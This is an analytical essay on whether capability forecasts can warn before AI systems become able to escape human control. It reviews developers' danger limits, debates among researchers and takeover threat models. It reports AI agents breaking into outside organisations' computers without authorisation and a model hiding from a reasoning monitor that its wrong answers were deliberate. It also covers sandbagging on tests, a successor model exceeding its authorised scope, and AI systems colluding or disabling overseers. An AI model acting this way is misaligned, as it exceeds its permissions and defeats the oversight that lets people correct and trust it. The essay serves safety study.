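In mid-2026, AI agents that leading developers were testing broke into outside organisations' computers without authorisation. The developers later identified and contained the agents. These events could be mistaken for a test of the threshold, in which the agents tried to escape and people were able to stop them.

But the incidents don't establish a lower bound on the threshold. METR investigated one of them and concluded that the agents seemed to act mainly to find out how the test would score them. If an agent never tries to escape permanently, we can't conclude that it would have failed. The incidents don't establish an upper bound either, because nobody permanently lost control.

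These incidents show that some parts of an escape work against real defences, and that agents sometimes take those steps without being told to. This should make the director think it somewhat more likely that the threshold is close. Suppose she had thought there was a 20% chance that it was within reach of the next few models. She thinks the chance of seeing such incidents by now would be 90% if the threshold was close and 60% if it was far away. Her estimate should then rise to about 27%. It doesn't rise further because agents could break into computers long before they could stay free.

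She can learn more about reaction margins from the incidents. Trouble became visible before a lasting escape, as supporters of iterative deployment had expected. But in the case METR investigated, OpenAI recognised its own agents as the attackers only after their target had disclosed the break-in. A useful margin has to cover delays like that. She also can't assume that the known incidents are typical, because people are most likely to discover the clumsiest ones.

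### Why bounds expire

A bound can stop helping the director because newer models overtake it or because a change in circumstances makes it false. METR's conclusion covered models in use between 16 February and 16 March 2026. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows almost fivefold in eight months. The threshold may still be above the capabilities of March's models, but that is little evidence that it will be above those of November's models. METR designed its assessment to be repeated periodically.

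New tools and permissions can make a lower bound on the threshold false even if the model stays the same. Stix and colleagues define an AI system to include a model's weights and the prompts and databases it works with. A bound holds only for the whole system that testers examined. Suppose the director knows that the threshold is above 50, and new permissions then lower it by 8 points. She now knows only that it is above 42, so she can no longer be sure that her model, at 45, is safe.

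The risk also depends on the number of copies. Suppose testers have shown that a model succeeds at some necessary step in less than 1% of attempts. If 100 copies each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds could be as high as 63%. To keep the risk from 1,000 copies below the director's limit of 1/101, the success rate would have to be under about one in 100,000. Testers would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident of that. Copies of the same model will often fail for the same reason, so the risk may grow more slowly than this. But copies might also work together and complete steps that none of them could complete alone.

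The threshold rises and falls with the strength of defences, so changes in defences can invalidate either kind of bound. An old lower bound may be too high if defences have weakened, and an old upper bound may be too low if they have strengthened. In the example with *L* = 4, precautions that raised the threshold by 5 points would raise the upper bound from 60 to 65, and the director could again build a model at 45.

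Tests can also go out of date. EleutherAI points out that when Anthropic ran newer tests on older models, it tended to find more misbehaviour than before. Johnston recommends that developers keep old models and continue to test them. If each new set of tests finds less new misbehaviour than the last, developers can estimate how much the original tests missed. For example, if successive tests put one model's rate of misbehaviour at 2.5%, 4%, 4.8% and 5%, the true rate is probably close to 5%, and the first tests caught only about half of it. The estimate comes late, but developers can use it to judge how far to trust a clean result on their newest model.

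A usable bound therefore has to specify the tools, permissions, number of copies and defences for which it holds. The director's forecast covers only what the model will be able to do. To compare her forecast with the bound, she also has to predict how people will use the model, including customers and employees who may give it access she never planned.

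## Danger limits that AI developers set in advance

An AI developer can declare a limit without a reliable bound on the capability level at which loss of control becomes possible. A declared limit is a capability level that the developer names in advance as calling for a set response, whether or not real danger begins there. Suppose a laboratory director announces that if a forecast puts any future model's success rate at breaking into defended networks above 20%, her laboratory will isolate the computers that hold the model before training starts. If the forecast is 30%, she has to isolate them, even though she doesn't know whether a model with that success rate could escape.

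The earlier worked example shows where such a limit should go. Her present model is at 40, and she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, so a model at *x* has a crossing risk of (*x* − 40)/60. She should stop when that risk exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 1, the best limit is

*x* = 40 + 60/(1 + *L*)

If *L* is 4, the limit is 52, well below the middle of the range. Under both the full calculation and a rule to stop above 52, she builds a model at 45 and refuses one at 70. If *L* is 100, the limit is about 40.6, barely above the model she already has. A declared limit of 52 would then be just as clear, but it would let her build a model at 45, which she should refuse.

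### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first published its limits in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

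On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent.

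OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks. But the score may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw in one task, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

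OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found new flaws in a hardened operating system and took full control of it within 12 hours.

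An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the first condition for the Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a strict reader could have argued that Astra fell short. OpenAI took the more cautious view. Even if it had forecast all these results perfectly, it would still have had to decide whether they met the condition.

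### Which decisions the limit changed

OpenAI got its warning from tests of an existing model, so it had to interrupt work in progress. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. With a perfect forecast, the company could have built those environments before training the model.

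The delays also had causes other than the limit. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI links that two-week pause to the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, citing both the incident and the evidence about Astra. This doesn't show how long the run would have waited if OpenAI had never declared a Critical level.

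The limit had a clearer effect on monitoring. Because of the judgement of 7 August, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, as well as during training and evaluations. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

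OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first statement and two days after the formal designation. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It had also trained the model to resist attempts to persuade it to give forbidden help with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in testing, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

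Reaching the limit therefore obliged OpenAI to put safeguards in place, but not to withhold the model. OpenAI's leadership decided, on the advice of an internal safety group, that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can check that OpenAI responded, but they have much less evidence about whether the response was adequate, because the full safeguards report is internal.

In biology, OpenAI has prepared further ahead. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it set out the safeguards it was adding. It is now preparing for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Astra fell short of the provisional cut-off on all four current tests for that level, but OpenAI has already held a workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to discuss the threats and how to test for them. A perfect forecast would be very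 useful here. It would show which future model will pass the cut-offs and how long OpenAI has to prepare, but not whether the cut-offs are in the right place. OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the cut-offs and acknowledges that they were difficult to set.

### Anthropic's limits for weapons and research speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets two limits for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower limit if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards aimed mainly at this danger.

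The higher limit concerns new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, a model reached the limit if it significantly helped a group such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and if the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, the model has to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

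The July limit is therefore harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model that made an expert team much faster but could not replace the specialist might have reached the February limit, but would not reach the July one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would reach only the July limit. Anthropic (2026) says in its changelog that it revised the limit to track the threat more closely. A forecaster who correctly predicted in February what the next model could do might still have been wrong about whether it would reach the limit, because the limit changed.

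Anthropic also has a limit for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this limit if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A doubling in the overall rate of AI progress also counts, if AI's own work is plausibly a large part of the cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI.

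Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on other things, such as computation.

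A forecast can trigger this limit directly, because Anthropic counts an expected doubling in the pace of AI capability improvement as well as an observed one. Such a doubling is hard to measure. METR's November estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is right at the limit, but its uncertainty range extends well above and below it. METR was also estimating the pace of one company's work, which may differ from the overall pace of capability improvement.

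Anthropic had already found it difficult to apply an earlier limit for AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that limit, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

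Better forecasts would also have helped Anthropic apply its first policy, which called for a safety buffer large enough that a model could be scaled up sixfold after testing without reaching a limit. In 2024, the company reported that it could not confidently predict the effects of such scaling with its methods and that it had relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

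### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

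One reason was that the limits had not worked as well as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic (2026) found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", particularly in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but it lacked the clear evidence of danger it had hoped to use to persuade governments and other companies to act.

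Anthropic's other reasons concerned the rest of the industry. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The director used the same reasoning when she accepted a higher risk of crossing the threshold because she expected a rival to build a similar model. Anthropic could misjudge its rivals, as she could.

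The February policy still contains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own measures do not yet match theirs. In April, Anthropic clarified that it is also free to pause in other circumstances.

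Outsiders will find these promises harder to check than the old pledge, because they now need to know how far ahead Anthropic believes it is, as well as whether a model has reached a limit and whether the safeguards are ready. But the company has also promised to publish reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Those reports could reveal dangers that a list of fixed limits would miss.

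### Limits that miss the danger

Under OpenAI's danger limits, the company rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Escape from human control is not one of these categories, and Stix and colleagues found that developers generally don't frame their limits as thresholds for loss of control. A model might become able to escape before it reached Critical in any category, or it might reach Critical in cybersecurity long before it could escape, as Astra presumably did.

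The ability to avoid monitoring isn't one of the three categories either, although it would help a model escape. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning. In one test, researchers told both models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that the answers were deliberately wrong. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% from Astra.

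It is harder to tell whether a model has reached a declared limit if the model can secretly underperform on tests. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this. Researchers had told Astra to underperform, so the result shows that it can, but not that it tends to. A perfect forecast would avoid the problem because it would not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

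Separate limits can also miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the director had set limits of 80 for both deception and long projects. The lopsided model described earlier, at 100 and 40, would trigger a response, while the balanced one, at 70 in both, would not. But if an escape requires both abilities, only the balanced model could cross the threshold.

Anthropic once had a limit much closer to escape, which covered autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this limit into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level to have some limit in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that a model at that level did not need the stricter safeguards.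 That judgment may well be right, but a developer that can move a limit as it learns can also move it because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell why it did.

The closest limit in Anthropic's current policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be skilled enough at independent action and deception to plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The limit depends on how people use a system as well as what it can do, so the director could not tell from her list alone whether her model would reach it. She would also have to predict what access her staff and customers would give it.

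### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was responding to how the model tended to behave, not to a new level of capability.

OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned in its system card that a lack of failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

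OpenAI released a model that had reached its highest cyber limit, then held back the next model because of how it behaved. The director could not have predicted the second decision from a perfect capability forecast. She could also set a limit on conduct and refuse to release any model that exceeded its permissions in more than one test in a thousand. But her forecast doesn't cover how a model tends to behave, so she would have to train the model to find out whether it met that standard.

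## Whether optimists still have reason to rely on forecasting

Optimists can use forecasts for more than warning people that the next model is the dangerous one. The director could also use her list to keep the steps between models small, or to prepare defences against abilities she knows are coming. The argument that a forecast gives no warning without a known threshold may not apply to these other uses.

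### Alarms, step sizes and preparation

Using a forecast as an alarm requires knowing where the threshold is, or at least having a good bound on it, but the director can use one to control the size of her steps without knowing either. Suppose her present model can complete month-long projects and has behaved well through a year of heavy use, and the forecast is that the next one will complete six-month projects. She can see that this is a large step and train a model in between, even though she doesn't know whether either model could escape. Dividing the step doesn't in itself make her less likely to cross the threshold, but she hopes each model's good behavior will carry over to the next. If a model slightly more capable than a well-behaved one is almost always well behaved too, she could cross the threshold without noticing and come to no harm, because the model on the far side wouldn't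 try to escape. So she needs evidence that good behavior carries over a step of the size she plans.

To prepare for a new model, the director of an AI lab needs a defence for each predicted ability and enough time to build it. Suppose her next model is due in nine months and is forecast to find unknown flaws in every major web browser. Browser makers could use today's models to look for those flaws first. Repairs that take six months would be finished in time, but if they take a year, the director has a reason to delay her model by three months. She can work this out without any opinion about where loss of control becomes possible. But she can't prepare this way for an ability missing from the forecast, or for a dangerous combination of abilities that are harmless separately.

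### Christiano on studying failures in the laboratory

Christiano, who expected gradual progress in the 2021 exchange, accepts that developers must get alignment right the first time a system could take over. But he thinks they can learn something useful from experiments and failures before then. He discussed this at length with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022.

Christiano said that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous, and measure whether their remedies work. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only because doing so serves some hidden long-term aim, but he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in advance if it arises at all.

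He described one result that he thought would persuade AI companies to slow down. Researchers place a system under an overseer that corrects it whenever it cheats, and the system behaves well. They then make the system more capable until it can disable the overseer, which it does immediately, without any earlier failed attempts.

Researchers can make the overseer in such an experiment as weak as they like, so the experiment would have its own low threshold, and they could watch what systems do on both sides of it. The director would learn whether good behaviour below a threshold is evidence of good behaviour above it, and which remedies make it better evidence, though she still wouldn't know where the real threshold is. She could use her forecast to decide how soon she needs these findings.

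Alfour doubted that laboratory results would hold in real use. A deployed system might start storing notes on the internet, for example, and researchers who examined only its internal numbers would then miss part of its reasoning. Christiano replied that researchers could test their tools on a weaker system that had somewhere to keep notes. He also asked why such a change should come at about the same time as the ability to cause a catastrophe. Alfour thought the change might itself cause the catastrophe.

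They also disagreed about using AI systems to help people judge the plans of other AI systems. Alfour imagined a planner that learns to plan years ahead, while its supervisors can only judge plans lasting a day and so approve a harmful plan they can't follow to the end. Christiano asked what would teach the planner to look further ahead without also teaching the supervisors to, since in his scheme both learn from the same data. The director could put his question to her forecaster. If the list shows the planner improving much faster than the supervisors at the same kinds of task, she knows her checks are getting weaker, wherever the threshold is.

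Christiano expected evidence of danger to give people more time to prepare. In a typical case that was heading for disaster, he thought concern might delay AI development by one or two years, but only by three to six months if the risks looked significant and rather subtle. He thought the plan could still fail if researchers demonstrated the danger without finding a cure, or trained away bad behaviour only up to the level that human judges can check. Deceptive systems might also give no sign of danger in the laboratory. Alfour was more pessimistic about demonstrations and expected people to find them unconvincing.

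### Small steps as induction

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had recently left his job in AI safety, wrote a long reply to Hubinger's post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Garriga-Alonso saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thinks current methods will be enough. He believes developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, since new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

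He compares the plan to mathematical induction, which proves a claim by showing that it holds for the first case and that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. His first case is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that he considers well aligned. Each aligned model then helps people align its successor. For most of its training, the successor is less capable than the model that checks it, so developers can establish its values early and try to keep them as it improves.

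Inferring each model's safety from the last resembles mathematical induction, except that any step might fail. If safety carries over from each model to the next with a probability of 99%, the chance that it survives 20 steps is about 82%. At 99.9%, it is about 98%. A developer could not easily tell which figure was correct, because 20 successes in a row would be likely with either. Smaller steps also mean more of them, and a developer who takes 40 steps instead of 20 has to roughly halve the risk at each one to keep the total risk the same.

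Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which people with limited expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger model. He later conceded that a proper test of the idea may have to wait for models that exceed human ability. Hubinger called the plan the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance, but said Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems directly.

Hubinger's main objection was that AI progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps growing. Another commenter, who had worked on an index that combines many benchmark results, asked what units he was using. If time horizons go from 16 hours to 32 and then to 64, the second gap is twice the first in hours, but each gap is one doubling. Progress on the index had been roughly linear. Hubinger answered that revenue from AI was growing exponentially, which he took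 as a sign that the set of tasks AI can do was growing similarly.

The director met this problem when she had to choose between hours and doublings, but here she can partly avoid it by testing directly how well each model can check the next. She can plant faults in the new model's work and count how many the old one finds. If the old model finds 90% in each of three generations, the steps between models have not grown in the way that worries Hubinger. If the figure falls from 90% to 80% and then 65%, they have, regardless of the unit used for capability. The test covers only the kinds of fault that researchers think to plant. It also has to be run on a model that already exists, because her forecast covers how capable the next model will be but not how honestly it will work.

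Hubinger had another worry, which is harder to answer with an argument by induction. A misaligned model that could not take over might still do much of the research on its successor, and could align that successor to itself instead of to people. Every later step might then work perfectly and still pass on the wrong values. EleutherAI's model of uncooperative labour includes a similar process. Garriga-Alonso expected developers to catch such sabotage by reading a model's written reasoning or using tools that examine its internal states. Hubinger was doubtful, because a model could spoil an experiment by reversing the sign of a result, which takes very little reasoning.

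*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* responds to the objection that today's models behave well only because they can't yet take over. It argues that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has seen them plot to take over the world. The first claim holds up less well now, because GPT-6 Astra could usually hide from a monitor that its wrong answers were deliberate. It was instructed to do so, so this isn't evidence that it plots. But a clean record of written reasoning is now weaker evidence that a model isn't plotting than it was when models couldn't hide their plans.

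Even researchers who favour small steps expect some steps to matter more than others. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can adapt their safeguards gradually as models improve. He added that they are still working on "easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because they can then do far more. A step could look small on the director's list of tasks and still make her model more powerful than people.

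Small steps also do little good if developers correct only what they can see. One alignment researcher, who expected growing failures long before any disaster, wrote that if people lost control anyway, they would have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all. Another reader thought developers were already missing such chances. In his account, a company notices a fault but invests too little in understanding it. By the time the fault interferes with the product, the company can't wait for a real solution, so it applies a patch that makes the fault rarer and harder to detect. Then it trains a more capable model and repeats the process. This could happen with steps of any size, even if the company had a perfect forecast of each one.

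### Carlsmith on preventing a takeover by any single system

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, asks whether the decisive moment has to come at all. He focuses on what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which AI systems have if they could disempower all of humanity by trying to. A single system might have this advantage, or a group might have it only if its members coordinated. Many systems might also seek power separately and together leave people with no control.

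He thinks people should work to ensure that no single system ever has the advantage, and that they might succeed. They would have to keep power spread widely enough, and improve defences fast enough, that the rest of the world could always stop any one system. This would mean continually raising the threshold for losing control to a lone system, so that it stayed above the system's capability. Forecasts would be valuable for this kind of preparation. If the director knew that her next model would be able to defeat the best existing intrusion detectors, defenders could replace the detectors before she trained it.

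The best defence against a very capable AI hacker may be another AI. People would then be safe from the hacker only as long as the defending systems didn't join it. Suppose a takeover would require three defending systems to cooperate with the attacker, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all three cooperate is one in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and always choose alike, it is one in ten. Even with a correct capability forecast for every system, the director might be unable to tell which figure was closer, because that depends on the systems' propensities and whether they can communicate.

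Carlsmith suggests cutting off unmonitored channels between AI systems and relying where possible on tools that aren't agents and that people can verify. Time between escapes also helps. People may be able to deal with one system's escape before another escapes in a different country six months later, but they might not cope with both in the same week. However, Carlsmith expects it to become hard to prevent highly capable systems from coordinating. If development continues without a pause, he thinks it likely that some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over together. He also points out that people won't necessarily know when they have reached that stage, so they might get no warning even under his plan.

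### Projects that allow one attempt

Yudkowsky's fullest answer to such plans is his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that some projects allow only one real attempt, and that clever precautions can improve the odds without changing that.

One of his examples is Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could repair it there, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to help preserve its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Iterative deployment depends on people being able to correct a system after they release it, and Viking 1 shows that a fault may disable that ability first.

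NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

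Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. Although the invasion was a continuous process, with one battalion following another, and French soldiers had many chances to win individual fights, France had only one chance to win the war before it fell.

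This last example also shows how valuable a forecast can be for preparation. The French planned their defence for the speed they expected of the German army, and it failed because the army was faster. A correct forecast would have given them a strong reason to fortify the gap, even if they did not know at what point France would become impossible to defend.

Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue against the idea that gradual progress makes AI safe to learn from. He says he never claimed that people can learn nothing from weaker systems. He repeats the argument behind Before and After, that lessons from survivable experiments must still hold in conditions that could kill everyone, however gradual the change. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. He gives a similar answer to people who want several superintelligent systems to keep one another in check.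 If that arrangement failed, nobody could try another, and he expects the systems to make a bargain that excludes humanity.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has argued that none of this shows the two situations to differ in ways that matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia even though nobody tested it there, so critics have to say which difference would make a safety measure fail. Shlegeris accepts that one obvious candidate is that a system working against its developers has reason to behave well until it can take over. If developers could be confident that their system was not working against them, he sees much less reason to expect trouble when it becomes able to take over.

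Yudkowsky replied with an example that used invented numbers. He supposed that two dozen things change between the conditions where failures are survivable and those where they aren't. Developers notice early signs of twelve of these changes, and they imagine and test for another six. Because the remaining six surprise them and a third of their solutions fail, he concluded that everyone dies.

Whether the solutions would be enough depends on how they fit together. Suppose there are six safety measures, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working after the surprises. If safety needs all six, the chance of success is only about 9%. If any one is enough, the chance of failure is about one in 730. One reader suggested this might be true of monitors that can each trigger a shutdown. But real measures are unlikely to be independent, because a system that learns to deceive one monitor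 may be able to deceive the others in the same way. If all six worked or failed together, the chance of failure would be one in three. A developer could therefore learn more about its safety by checking whether its measures share a weakness than by adding a seventh.

Shlegeris also questioned whether so many things would change at once, since machine learning doesn't usually produce that many abrupt breaks. Yudkowsky asked whether he expected comfortable intervals between the points at which AI systems could outsmart any individual, outsmart humanity, improve themselves and take over, so that there would be only one problem to solve at a time. Shlegeris said he did not.

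Much of the remaining disagreement is about quantities. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, wrote in reply to Yudkowsky's essay that each level of capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can lower it substantially by preparing with weaker systems. How much they can lower it depends on how much time they have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He thought the essay did nothing to settle these questions, which is a fair criticism. Two lost spacecraft show that careful engineers with a good theory can fail, but not how often AI developers would. Viking 1 had also worked on Mars for six years before its engineers lost it.

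A commenter from the AI Futures Project treats both "first" and "critical" in the phrase "first critical try" as matters of degree. An attempt is less of a first if developers have already run realistic tests, and less critical if other safeguards would catch a failure. Realistic tests are harder to design for AI than for rockets or cars, because an AI may try to work out whether it is being tested. He guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at a single such attempt. He expects several attempts, since each generation of AI will help build the next, and the chance of succeeding at two independent attempts would be four in nine. He puts the chance of failure under companies' current plans at 80% or 90%, largely because the companies are racing one another.

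These are guesses, but his distinction shows where a forecast can help. If developers know which abilities the next model will have, they know what a realistic test must include and which safeguards the model might get past. They can then make the attempt less of a first and less critical, even if they don't know whether it is the one where loss of control becomes possible.

### What pessimists can conclude

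Capability forecasts don't show where the threshold is, which also limits what pessimists can claim. If the director doesn't know where the threshold is, she can't conclude either that her next model is safe or that it is past the threshold.

Carlsmith makes the related point that the irreversibility of a failure makes it worse but is not evidence of how likely it is. The first sip from a new bottle of water, for example, is a critical try, because someone who drank poison would get no chance to learn from it. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely.

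A pessimist can fill this gap by adding a premise about the stakes. Under the earlier rule, the director should refuse even a 0.1% risk of crossing the threshold if her loss would be more than 999 times her gain. Someone who thinks that crossing would probably cause human extinction may well believe the loss is that large. She can consistently demand a halt while thinking that the next model is almost certainly below the threshold.

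Her case then rests on the size of the loss and on a crossing risk that isn't negligible, and she has to defend both. She can't infer either from not knowing where loss of control becomes possible. The director found that her own crossing risk depended on whether she counted in hours or in doublings.

Critics of such a pessimist often point out that she would also have stopped earlier models, which turned out to be harmless. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because someone who rightly refuses a 2% risk will find, 98 times out of 100, that nothing would have happened. But whenever the model would have been safe, refusing gives up its benefits, so she has to weigh those losses and the chance that a less careful developer will go ahead anyway.

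An estimate of the risk over the whole future of AI doesn't establish that people should stop now. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article adds that one chance in 20 might still make AI the greatest threat humanity faces. If the only choice were between building advanced AI and never building it, a 5% risk would justify stopping whenever extinction was more than 19 times as bad as success was good. But most of that 5% might come from models several steps after the present one. To argue for stopping at the present model, a pessimist would have to show that the next step carries enough of the risk to justify stopping, or that stopping after it would be too late or too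 difficult.

She should also say what people would do with the time. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard the world tries to reduce it, and has estimated that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7%. A pause would be much more useful if researchers spent it running Christiano's experiments than if everyone just waited.

### Acting without a single alarm

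Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once, and that people should therefore act without one. He relied on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

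Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes groups slow to respond to danger. She doubts that alarms solve this problem, or that people need alarms to respond. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, a person sitting with actors stayed in the room even with a real fire alarm ringing. People more often escape danger because someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to look, and they grow more concerned as they compare what they have noticed. Scientists' concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in a similar way, as a few raised the problem and investigated, and others gradually joined them.

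Grace therefore rejects the step from "there will be no alarm" to "act now". Someone who had judged that no action was needed should not change her mind merely because no alarm is coming. She should keep reading the evidence, and allow for her own bias towards staying calm and that of everyone around her. Similarly, each new list in the director's forecasts may raise or lower her estimate of the crossing risk a little, and she can slow down, add defences or stop at different points.

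However, gradual concern has to grow faster than the danger, and Grace admits that the usual process isn't obviously adequate. Her method is also less reliable for AI than for fire, because a capable system might hide the evidence that people would otherwise have compared, until it was too late to act.

She also observes that fire alarms exist because people built them. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings, before anyone could accuse them of panic. The limits that AI developers declare are similar alarms. With a perfect forecast, such an alarm could ring before training began, but its builders would still have to decide how sensitive to make it. The less they know about where loss of control becomes possible, the more false alarms they must be willing to accept.
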